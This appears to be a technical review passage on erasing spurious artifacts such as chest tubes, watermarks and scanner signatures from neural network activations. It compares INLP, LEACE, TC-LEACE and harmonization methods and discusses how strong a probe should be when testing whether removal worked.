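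Four example pictures each have a task activation and an artifact activation, written in that order. Those with the artifact are at (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 2), and those without it are at (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, −2). A classifier that uses only the artifact activation gets all four right, and the nearest pictures lie 1 unit from its boundary. Weights of (0.5, 1) also get all four right, but the nearest pictures are now 1.12 units away, so an SVM would use this tilted boundary. The task activation has the same sign as the artifact activation in only two of the four pictures, but those two are nearest the boundary.

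Projecting out (0.5, 1) moves the picture at (0.5, 1) to (0, 0) and the picture at (0.5, −2) to (1.2, −0.6). Both pictures had a task activation of 0.5, so a task classifier that used only the first unit gave them the same score before the projection. Afterwards, its scores differ depending on the artifact. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the first round of INLP causes this kind of mixing and later rounds can't undo it. Each further round that finds a new direction shrinks the activations, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

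They tested this on text. They trained their task classifiers on examples that all shared one value of the unwanted concept, so the classifiers didn't use the concept and a correct removal would have left their answers unchanged. They varied how often the task and concept labels agreed in the data given to INLP, from 50 percent (no association) to 99 percent.

- One task was to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, with the presence of negation words as the concept. Except in the data without any association, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing.
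- On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60 percent under the same conditions.
- On synthetic sentences, where the task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length, accuracy fell to 50 percent at every level of association, and faster when the association was stronger.

Stopping early didn't solve the problem. When the labels in the synthetic data agreed 80 percent of the time, accuracy dropped at about the seventh round. By then, changing the sentence length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the repair.

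These experiments kept the task classifier frozen, so they overstate the loss for anyone who retrains the last layer. They also tested INLP, which removes classifier weight directions over several rounds. Mean projection and LEACE remove only one direction, but they can also mix the artifact with the task, as in the example with the coordinate W − 0.6Z. INLP's first author accepts that such failures can be constructed but maintains that the methods are effective in practice.

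### Artifacts with several forms

A watermark can sit in different corners, and rulers vary in color, length and angle. Each form can shift the activations differently. Suppose a watermark on the left moves a picture's activations from (0, 0) to (2, 0), one on the right moves them to (0, 2), and both are equally common. The difference in means between watermarked and clean pictures is (1, 1). Projecting it out leaves left-hand watermarks at (1, −1), right-hand ones at (−1, 1) and clean pictures at (0, 0). The group means now match, so linear guardedness holds for "watermark or none". But the watermarked pictures lie on both sides of the clean ones, so a nonlinear probe can detect them, and a linear probe can tell left-hand watermarks from clean pictures.

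The remedy is to label the forms separately and equalize the means of all three groups, which takes two directions. With k forms it can take up to k directions, just as LEACE removed 17 dimensions for 18 parts of speech. Bareeva and colleagues extend P-ClArC to several directions by making the CAVs the columns of a matrix V and removing everything they span:

h(x) = x − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(x − z)

The middle factor corrects for CAVs that aren't perpendicular to each other. They used the formula to remove several artifacts rather than several forms of one, but the calculation is the same. Removing each additional direction can also remove useful information. When they removed ten artifacts from VGG16 this way, its accuracy on clean bird pictures fell from 92 to 5 percent. A ruler can lie anywhere at any angle, so no list of its forms is complete.

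### Counting INLP rounds

The number of INLP rounds needed before linear probes fail is a rough measure of how widely a feature is spread. For gender in word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "she" and "he". A linear classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7 percent accuracy after they removed the hand-picked directions, but with only 54.4 percent after INLP, so the hand-picked directions evidently left out many of the ways the vectors carry gender. For the biographies, the team used 100 classifiers on word counts, 150 on word vectors and 300 on BERT's activations.

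The team chose the last three figures as settings, so they don't show the smallest number that would have worked. The number of rounds can also differ from the number of dimensions removed. The word-vector classifiers had to tell male, female and neutral words apart, so one round could remove more than one direction.

A high count doesn't prove that many directions are needed either, as the result on equal group means implies. *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment on gender in the language model GPT-2. After the author projected out one classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90 percent accuracy, down from 95. RLACE, which trains the projection and the classifier against each other, found a single direction whose removal lowered accuracy to about 50 percent. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6.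 The author attributes the difference to the classifier finding the direction with the cleanest separation and RLACE finding the one with the largest shift. This resembles the difference between a filter and a pattern.

INLP can find so many directions because a single shift affects the values along most of them. If a tube shifts every unit by the same small amount, any direction that isn't perpendicular to this shift carries some information about the tube. The number of directions still matters when the artifact direction is poorly estimated, because it indicates how many others a linear probe could use if the projection removes the wrong one.

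### Clean images along the artifact direction

P-ClArC assumes that clean images hardly vary along the artifact direction. Bareeva and colleagues tested this in ResNet18 with their most accurate CAVs, the patterns fitted on generated pairs. In one experiment, they added a green box to a third of the training images of one bird class and relabeled those images as class 1, so the network learned to predict class 1 whenever the box appeared. They then compared the positions of 500 clean images along the box direction with those of images with the box.

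Clean pictures varied considerably in their scores on the box direction. Clean birds of class 1 scored especially high, so projecting out that direction pushed them toward the other class. In the skin dataset, clean pictures with pale skin or white patches scored high on the light-reflection direction, and those features may matter for the diagnosis.

There are two possible causes. The estimate may contain something other than the artifact, in which case better examples would help. Or the network may represent the artifact and a legitimate feature along the same line, in which case projecting out even a perfectly estimated direction would damage clean pictures. This is plausible for the green box, since training had taught the network to treat the box as evidence for class 1. Bareeva and colleagues respond by applying the projection only when a detector finds the artifact or when the network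 predicts a class associated with it. Clean pictures then mostly keep their activations, but pictures with the artifact still lose whatever else lies along the line.

### Checking a direction before using it

The most direct check is to insert the artifact into clean images and compare the resulting activation shifts with the CAV. To insert real band-aids, Pahde and colleagues automatically cut them out of skin photographs and pasted them onto clean ones. If the shifts from different pictures point in clearly different directions, removing a single direction won't remove the whole artifact. But when a green box was inserted into bird pictures, it sometimes covered the beak, so the difference between the original and altered pictures included the missing beak. Averaging over many such pairs reduces this error only if the box covers different things in different pictures.

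Refitting the CAV on random subsets shows how much it depends on the sample. Filter-CAVs can change with the random seed when data are scarce. Stability is necessary but doesn't establish that the direction is correct, since a CAV biased toward the disease will have the same bias in every subset. Two checks can reveal this bias: comparing a CAV fitted on all patients with one fitted within a single diagnosis, and testing a filter on images where artifact and diagnosis disagree. Kumar and colleagues compare a probe's accuracy on such cases with that of a probe trained on examples with the same task label. In their synthetic data, INLP's probes did very badly on this test in the early rounds.

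A CAV belongs to one layer, so these checks need repeating at every layer where a repair might be made. In convolutional networks, the CAV also depends on how one summarizes each channel. Suppose a timestamp adds 10 to a channel at 2 of its 49 positions. The channel's average rises by only 0.4, while its maximum may rise by 10, or by only 1 if another part of the image already produced a 9. A change in brightness affects all positions, so it shows up clearly in the average. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) uses the maximum. If the CAVs from averages and maxima lead to very different repairs, it is worth testing both on image pairs.

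The same paper describes how to improve the labels used to fit a CAV. The method ranks all pictures by their position along the CAV, and someone then inspects the highest-scoring ones that have no artifact label, corrects the labels and fits the CAV again. Some of the inspected pictures will show forms of the artifact missing from the first examples. Others will be free of the artifact, like the skin photographs with white patches, and will show what else a projection along this direction would remove.

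## How well can the artifact be read after projection?

In theory, a chest tube can still be read from the activations after a perfect linear projection, either within a single diagnosis, with a nonlinear probe, or on images not used to fit the projection. He et al. measured how much of this information remains in real activations, first for chest tubes and then for 85 pairs of facial attributes.

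In their privacy scenario, a hospital shares activations from its X-rays for training pneumothorax classifiers but wants to keep secret which patients have chest tubes. The fresh probe represents an attacker who knows some patients' tube status and tries to infer it for the others. The same measurement matters for repairing a shortcut, because a classifier trained on the repaired activations can use the tube only if they still carry information about it.

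### The chest tube experiment

In CANDID-PTX, experts outlined the tubes by hand, so the labels are more reliable than those of an automatic tool. The 19,237 X-rays divide as follows:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

The main network was RAD-DINO, which other researchers had trained on chest X-rays without using diagnoses, so it had not been trained to detect pneumothorax. He and colleagues picked CANDID-PTX partly because it does not appear in the network's documented training data. They used the activations of the last layer, so no later layers were involved. The results therefore concern what information the activations contain, not how a classifier with a known shortcut uses it.

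The team divided the patients into five groups and used each group once as the test set. They used four fifths of the remaining patients to fit LEACE and train the pneumothorax classifiers, and the other fifth to train the probes. Setting aside a tenth of each part for validation left roughly 11,000 X-rays for fitting LEACE and 2,800 for training the probes.

They trained a logistic regression probe, which is linear, and a small neural network probe, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers. In each round they kept whichever probe did better on the validation patients.

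The most informative figure is the within-class AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a patient with a tube above a patient without one when both have the same diagnosis. The probe also receives the diagnosis as an input, so it can score sick and healthy patients differently, but the diagnosis alone doesn't help because both patients in a pair share it. CANDID-PTX has about 2.4 million pairs in which both patients have a pneumothorax and 2.7 million in which neither does, so about half of the score depends on the 170 X-rays that show a tube but no pneumothorax.

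A probe trained on a few thousand pictures can score above 0.5 by luck. To measure this noise, the team shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis before training. Nearly all the resulting scores were below 0.578, so the team counted only scores above that value as leakage.

### What the probes could read

This table gives the AUROCs on test patients. The last column is for TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that works within each diagnosis.

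| Target and reader | Before | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from activations alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within class, better probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within class, logistic probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting patients had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every round, as the theory requires. On new patients, the better probe still had an AUROC of 0.771 within a diagnosis (95 percent interval 0.744 to 0.797), keeping nearly three quarters of its original margin above chance. LEACE weakened the logistic probe much more, lowering its AUROC from 0.822 to 0.606.

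The logistic probe could be picking up either the leakage that must remain within a diagnosis or sampling error in the fitted direction. To separate the two, He and colleagues refitted LEACE on data that included the test patients but not the patients used to train the probe. The equal-means guarantee held exactly on that data. The logistic probe's AUROC fell from 0.608 to 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and from 0.604 to 0.530 among those with one. Sampling error explains a good part of the linear leakage, but not all. Sampling error matters less for the MLP, which still reached an AUROC of 0.740 within a diagnosis.

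Results were similar for two other networks, BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and their captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on general images. After LEACE, the MLP reached a within-class AUROC of 0.731 on BiomedCLIP's activations and 0.723 on DINOv2's. The reported scores were lower, 0.648 and 0.671, because they are for the selected probe, which was sometimes the logistic one. Each validation set held only one to nine X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to compare the probes within that group.

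This scarcity is the main weakness of the medical result. Each test set contained only 34 X-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax, and the experiment covers one artifact, one diagnosis and one hospital. The team had also explored the same X-rays before fixing its hypotheses, and its confidence intervals don't include variation from retraining the probes. The gap between 0.771 and 0.5 is too large for these problems to explain, but the figure could well be different at a second hospital.

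### Why two common checks pass

A common check is whether a linear probe's AUROC drops to 0.5 on the fitting data, which LEACE guarantees. A more careful check tests the probe on new patients and compares its AUROC with that from ranking patients by diagnosis alone. In this experiment, a probe given only the activations reached 0.804 after LEACE, below the 0.886 from diagnosis alone. But a probe also given the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same disease status, so the activations retained information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't provide.

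The counts in CANDID-PTX explain the contradiction. Pick one patient with a tube and one without:

- In 78 percent of such pairs, only the patient with the tube has a pneumothorax.
- In 1 percent, only the patient without the tube has one.
- In the remaining 20 percent, the two share a diagnosis.

Ranking by diagnosis gets the first group right, gets the second wrong, and ties on the third, which counts as half, so its AUROC is about 0.886. To match this, a probe that ignores the diagnosis and responds only to tubes has to do very well on the first group. That is difficult after LEACE, because equalizing the overall means also weakens or reverses the disease signal that would have helped. Suppose a probe ranks 75 percent of the same-diagnosis pairs correctly and 82 percent of the others. Its overall AUROC is about 0.81, well below 0.886, even though it clearly detects tubes within a diagnosis.

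A probe score above 0.886, such as the 0.934 reached before the repair, proves that the activations contain information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, but a lower score does not show whether they do. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the AUROC within each diagnosis for both linear and nonlinear probes.

### The diagnosis classifier after erasure

He and colleagues trained a linear classifier and an MLP to detect pneumothorax from the repaired activations, as recipients of those activations might. They then used each classifier's pneumothorax score to rank patients by tube status.

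Before the repair, the linear classifier's scores predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.909. A perfect pneumothorax detector would reach 0.886, so the higher value fits the idea that the tube was serving as a shortcut. After LEACE, the AUROC for predicting the tube was 0.569 from a linear classifier's scores but still 0.880 from the MLP's.

The last number shows that LEACE constrained only the linear classifier. An MLP can recover the disease by a nonlinear route, and the association between disease and tube then returns with it. The number is just under 0.886, so it doesn't show that the MLP used the tube. A classifier that ignored tubes and recognized the disease well would produce a similar value, since most patients with tubes have a pneumothorax.

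This constraint made the linear classifier worse at detecting pneumothorax. Its AUROC for telling a pneumothorax with a tube from an X-ray with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614, close to the 0.62 in the earlier worked example. For a pneumothorax without a tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. The classifier went from detecting treated patients better than untreated ones to detecting them much worse. The MLP's overall AUROC for pneumothorax dropped by only 0.021.

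### Erasing within each diagnosis

TC-LEACE, short for task-conditional LEACE, equalizes the means with and without a tube inside each diagnosis and leaves the overall means free to differ.

The formula is the one for LEACE, except that P projects onto the plane that contains two whitened directions, Ac₀ and Ac₁, where c₀ and c₁ are again the covariances between activations and tube among healthy and sick patients. It removes two dimensions, or one if the two directions coincide. Fitting it takes labels for both tube and diagnosis, but the finished formula applies to a new X-ray without either. Afterward, the remaining overall link satisfies

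Cov(r(x), Z) = (t₁ − t₀) Cov(r(x), W)

where t₁ and t₀ are the shares of sick and healthy patients with a tube, 39 percent and 1 percent in CANDID-PTX. The tube is linearly visible over all patients only to the extent that the disease is visible and tubes are more common among the sick.

The within-class AUROC was 0.767 after TC-LEACE and 0.771 after LEACE, so the two methods hid the tube about equally well by that measure. The linear pneumothorax classifier lost 0.042 after TC-LEACE and 0.176 after LEACE. It also separated sick from healthy patients better among X-rays that show no tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 after TC-LEACE and 0.808 after LEACE. This suggests that the classifier did better not only because TC-LEACE let it keep the shortcut.

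A check that uses only the activations would rank TC-LEACE and LEACE in the wrong order. TC-LEACE scores higher (0.857 versus 0.804) because it preserves the part of the tube signal that can already be predicted from the diagnosis.

TC-LEACE works less well where data are scarce. It estimates the direction for patients without a pneumothorax from about 100 X-rays with a tube, in a space of 768 dimensions. In that group, the logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.608 after LEACE. When the team fitted the eraser on data that included the test patients, the logistic probe fell to 0.502 for these patients and 0.483 for those with a pneumothorax. The MLP still had a within-class AUROC of 0.655, so even erasing the right linear target leaves nonlinear information about the tube.

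He and colleagues also tested post-hoc orthogonalization, a repair that other researchers had proposed for chest X-rays. It subtracts the overall mean difference, m₁ − m₀, from the activations of every X-ray that shows a tube, so it requires knowing which X-rays show one. The repair made the tube easier to read. The MLP's within-class AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO's activations and from 0.803 to 0.946 on BiomedCLIP's.

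The earlier formula m₁ − m₀ = s + gu, where s is the tube's effect and u the disease's, explains this. Among patients with the same diagnosis, only s separates those with a tube from those without. Subtracting s + gu removes s but also shifts every patient with a tube by −gu. In CANDID-PTX g is 0.77, so each of them moves more than three quarters of the distance from sick to healthy. A projection applies the same map to every picture, but this method uses the tube label to decide which pictures to move, so it encodes the label in the activations.

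### Facial attributes

He and colleagues used CelebA to study how the results depend on the strength of the association, which one medical pair can't show. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". In each pair of attributes, one stands in for the diagnosis and the other for the tube. These attributes are real properties of faces, not artifacts, so the experiment tests the erasure methods rather than shortcuts themselves.

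The team explored photographs of a fifth of the people and did not look at the remaining 161,840 photographs until it had fixed its hypotheses. Of 100 attribute pairs chosen in advance, 85 had enough photographs of every combination. The gap corresponding to g ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was largest for smiling and high cheekbones. The activations came from four general-purpose image networks (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE).

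| Probe after LEACE | AUROC for the erased attribute |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the fitting data | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| MLP, tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

Each range spans the averages for the four networks. Sampling error alone could explain the second row. With roughly 93,000 photographs to fit the eraser, the earlier formula for what remains on new photographs gives about 0.55 for an attribute that half of the photographs show, and more for rarer attributes. The third row differs because more data for fitting LEACE would not help against a nonlinear probe.

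When the probes were also given the task attribute, the within-class AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900. LEACE left 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the probes' original advantage over guessing, compared with nearly three quarters for the chest tubes. This may be because each probe was trained on about 23,000 photographs, compared with 2,800 X-rays for the chest tubes, and an MLP needs many examples to find a nonlinear pattern. Facial attributes may also leave more nonlinear traces in these networks.

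Linear leakage within a class grew with the association between artifact and label. On CLIP's activations, a logistic probe that knew the task attribute reached 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. TC-LEACE reduced the damage to linear task classifiers mainly in that third, and it was slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest association. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for twelve tests. Its benefit thus depends on a strong association, which is usual when a shortcut arises.

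### When the repaired pictures give away their labels

Work on text had raised similar doubts before researchers applied these methods to medical images. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) recounts two examples. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg argued that adversarial removal leaks information. This method trains a network together with an opponent that tries to predict the unwanted attribute, and rewards the network when the opponent fails. Barrett and colleagues challenged Elazar and Goldberg's conclusions a year later. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg examined word vectors from which other researchers had tried to remove gender. They found that the gender information remained in a less obvious form and could be recovered from the distances between words.

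Johansson found that projection can create such a pattern by itself. If someone fits a mean projection on a set of pictures and then shares those same pictures' activations, the projected activations of pictures with and without a tube have exactly the same mean, which we can place at 0. Suppose there are four pictures with a tube and one of them lies at 3 along some direction. The other three must average −1 there to keep the mean at 0. The picture at 3 is therefore 4 steps from the average of the other pictures with a tube, but only 3 steps from the average of the pictures without one.

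By the same reasoning, leaving out any picture and assigning it to the group with the nearer mean always gives the wrong answer, unless the picture lies exactly on its group's mean. Unrelated labels would give some right answers by chance, so a score of zero is strong evidence about the labels.

His experiments applied INLP to product reviews with positive or negative ratings, and to random numbers with random labels. He represented the reviews by weighted word counts or by BERT's activations. In 32-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on most of the data and tests it on the rest, accuracy fell far below one half after a few rounds of INLP, and with word counts it fell almost immediately to zero. A review's nearest neighbor also tended to have the opposite rating.

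This arrangement makes it possible to rebuild the labels without knowing any of them. Johansson divided the items into two groups whose members were as unlike each other as possible, the reverse of ordinary clustering. The two groups often matched the original ratings perfectly, especially when there were many more dimensions than examples. The method could even recover random labels, because the projection had added information about them to random numbers that previously held none.

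In the four-picture example, the other three had to move to −1 to balance the one at 3. With 1,000 pictures in the group, the others would need to average only about −0.003. This may be why the effect was weaker in larger datasets, though Johansson has no theory of how the effect depends on the number of examples and dimensions. He also proved the result only for mean projection.

The effect applies to the pictures used for fitting, so a hospital that uses a repaired classifier on new patients avoids it. A team can also avoid it by fitting the eraser on separate data, as He and colleagues did for their main results. Anyone who evaluates a repair by cross-validation on the fitting data should treat accuracy well below chance as a warning, not as evidence of thorough removal. Measures that compare whole groups can miss the problem. In the experiments on reviews, a standard measure of the distance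 between the positive and negative groups kept shrinking while the ratings became easier to reconstruct.

### Scanner and hospital signatures

Scanners, staining and imaging settings also leave artifacts, which are hard to avoid because every image comes from some machine. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain scans from six hospitals to 12 × 12 × 12 points and trained a linear probe to name the hospital. The probe scored 0.95 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network with random weights did about as well as two trained ones, so a classifier's activations can contain a hospital's signature even if the classifier never learned it.

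Medical researchers usually respond with harmonization, which adjusts the measurements from each site to agree with the others. A widely used method, ComBat, shifts and rescales each measurement for each site while keeping differences that go with age, sex or diagnosis. Like mean projection, the shift is meant to remove the difference in means that a linear probe would use. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, found that the origin of brain scans was still easy to detect after careful preprocessing, even with age and sex matched between two studies.

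Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, attributed part of the scanner information that remains after ComBat to the correlations between measurements. Suppose two scanners both report an average thickness of 2.5 millimeters, with the same spread, for a region in the left half of the brain and its counterpart in the right. The two values rise and fall together on the first scanner but vary independently on the second. No weighted sum of the two values has a different mean on the two scanners, so a linear probe performs at chance. But a patient with a thick left region and a thin right one was probably scanned on the second scanner, and a nonlinear classifier can learn that.

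They used scans of 505 people from 64 sites in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Each scan provided 62 measurements of cortical thickness, so they harmonized ordinary measurements rather than a network's activations. After removing linear effects of age, sex and diagnosis, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell whether a scan came from a Siemens machine. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the patients.

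| Data | Median AUROC for Siemens scanners | Median AUROC for Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Unharmonized | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| ComBat | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| CovBat | 0.46 | 0.79 |

CovBat is the team's extension of ComBat. After the ordinary adjustment, it finds the main directions along which the measurements vary together and also harmonizes each scan's position along them, which brings the correlations at different sites closer together. The random forest could then no longer identify the scanner, but it still predicted the disease as well as before.

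The 0.46 should be treated with some caution because half of the splits scored between 0.44 and 0.48, slightly but consistently below chance. The team harmonized all patients before splitting them, so this could be a mild form of the effect Johansson described. Chen and colleagues report that their results largely held when they fitted CovBat on only part of the data. But in simulations with 25 patients per site and 48 or more measurements, CovBat could make the site easier to detect, presumably because the correlations are poorly estimated from such small groups.

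A similar pattern appears in the activations of a large pretrained network for tissue slides. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, collected 5,036 stained slides of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals and subtracted each hospital's mean activations from those of its slides. Identifying a slide's hospital from its 15 nearest neighbors was right for 91.0 percent of the slides before the subtraction and 70.9 percent afterward. Always naming the largest hospital would be right for 52 percent. The subtraction reduced the difference between the hospitals' means from 35.96 to 0.54 on the team's measure, so most of the hospital information still present in the neighbors came from other differences between the hospitals' activations.

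Two methods that also adjust each hospital's correlations lowered the accuracy to 58.7 and 57.0 percent but did not improve tumor detection at hospitals left out of training. With the team's own slide classifier, the AUROC for tumors was 0.820 without adjustment, 0.827 after subtracting the means, and 0.814 and 0.825 with the two stronger methods. Vanchhay and colleagues conclude that the remaining correlations identify the hospital but are irrelevant to the diagnosis. That is plausible for this task, in which tumors were present at every hospital and made up between 29 and 49 percent of the slides. The conclusion would be riskier if nearly all the tumors had come from one hospital, because a classifier could then benefit from learning the hospital signature that the adjustment left behind.

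## How strong should the probe be that tests for removal?

After LEACE, the logistic probe that He and colleagues trained on chest X-rays had a within-class AUROC of 0.606 for tubes, while their small neural network reached 0.771 on the same activations. Whether a repair appears to have worked can therefore depend on the probe.

A linear probe can be too weak, because later layers combine units nonlinearly and may detect a tube that the probe misses. A probe with enough weights and training examples can also be too strong, because it may combine traces of the tube that no later layer would combine. It may even learn what a tube looks like from the image detail left in the activations, as it could from the X-ray itself, and then its score shows little more than that tubes are visible on X-rays.

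Most research on probe strength uses probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. The definitions also apply to artifacts, but the numerical results may not.

### What an unlimited probe would find

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information:

I(Z; x) = H(Z) − H(Z | x)

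H(Z) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to state it when one knows only how common tubes are. In CANDID-PTX, where 7.4 percent of the pictures show a tube, H(Z) is 0.38 bits per picture. H(Z | x) is the average number of bits still needed when one also knows the activations x.

Nobody can calculate H(Z | x) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an estimate that is never too low. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. Subtracting it from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. By this standard, a linear probe that does no better than guessing after LEACE shows only that the activations hold at least 0 bits about the tube.

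They then make an argument that undermines the whole exercise. BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. Processing can't add information about a label, and a reversible step can't lose any, so BERT's activations must hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. By the same argument, if an image network never gives two different X-rays the same activations, and an expert can see the tubes in the X-rays, the activations hold nearly all of the 0.38 bits, even if the network has never learned anything about tubes.

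An unlimited probe could detect a tube after nearly every projection, and after nearly every pruning of a few units, so nearly all of these removals would fail the test. A projection is not invertible, but removing one direction gives two X-rays the same activations only if they differed exactly along that direction. In real networks a tube shifts each X-ray's activations a little differently, so 19,237 X-rays described by 768 numbers each will almost surely remain distinct after losing one dimension. The probe could then identify each X-ray and look up whether it shows a tube.

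Real probes fall far short of this limit. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations identify the word, so they must hold at least as much information as its fastText vector. Yet in Turkish the best BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while the best fastText probe left 0.23. The BERT probe did at least as well as the fastText probe, as the theory requires, in only five of the eleven languages. With a finite dataset, the probes could not extract all the information in BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers study how easy information is to extract rather than how much there is.

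### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already tried to separate what the activations contain from what the probe learns by itself. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept at every occurrence. A probe can learn this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This table gives percentages for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

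| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network learned random tags almost as well. Dropout, the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and penalties on large weights could raise it, but only at some settings.

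A control task for X-rays could assign random labels to patients instead of words. One would label each patient "tube" or "no tube" at random, give that label to all of the patient's X-rays, and test the probe on further X-rays from the same patients. Suppose a large probe on projected activations detects real tubes with 88 percent accuracy and learns the random labels with 84 percent, while a small probe reaches 80 and 55 percent. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 4 points for the large probe and 25 for the small one. The small probe is better evidence that some information about the tube survived the projection, because the large one could have recognized patients and remembered who had a tube.

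Testing on new patients is a simpler way to rule out that kind of memorization. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, omits control tasks partly because its test words never occur in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels for inputs. If each picture gets its own random label, every probe performs at chance on new pictures, so computing selectivity just subtracts the same constant from every score.

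The control score also depends on the language model, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialized language model replaced the trained one. A projection that does general damage to the activations could therefore lower the control score and raise selectivity without affecting the artifact.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language, and that low selectivity doesn't mean the information is absent. Selectivity is also a poor guide for removal tests. Linear and similarly simple probes were the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, but a projection is designed to defeat linear probes, so choosing the probe by selectivity would make the repair more likely to pass. Hewitt and Liang also found that on a harder task, identifying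 which word another word depends on in a sentence, a neural network reached 92.3 percent and the simpler probe 89.0, which suggests that the simpler probe missed some of the grammatical information.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurately it predicts labels. They imagine a sender who transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Encoding a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label, so accurate predictions shorten the message. The receiver must also obtain the probe, and the description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe.

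In the online code, the receiver gets the probe indirectly. The first t₁ labels cost log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both parties then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its activations)

Here p is the probability given by the probe trained on all earlier blocks. A probe that learns quickly needs fewer bits to encode the later blocks. In this invented example, half of 1,000 pictures show a tube.

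| Pictures | Bits before the repair | Bits after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 40 | 100 |
| 201 to 400 | 60 | 190 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 150 | 360 |
| Total | 350 | 750 |

Suppose a probe trained on all 1,000 pictures reaches the same accuracy with and without the projection. The probe can still detect the tube after the projection, but the description length shows that the probe needs many more examples to learn to do so. Accuracy alone would suggest that the projection did nothing.

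Voita and Titov's ELMo results show how differently the two measures can behave. Each cell gives the value for real part-of-speech tags, then the value for Hewitt and Liang's random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (percent) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags could still be encoded in a much shorter message.

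The variational code includes the probe's own description in the total code length. Sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights, and training finds a distribution β for those weights. The total is the divergence of β from α plus the expected code length of the labels. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, and the training method also removes unneeded units, which shows how large a probe the task requires. The two codes agreed closely, and the results were stable over ten probe settings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes them as the two standard ways to compute code lengths for deep networks.

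For rare artifacts, compression needs to be measured against a code based on how common the artifact is. Voita and Titov measure it against a code that gives every label equal probability, which uses 1 bit per picture for a tube label. A code based on how common tubes are in CANDID-PTX uses 0.38 bits, so it compresses the labels 2.6-fold without reading any activations. Only a message shorter than 0.38 bits per picture shows that a probe found information about tubes in the activations.

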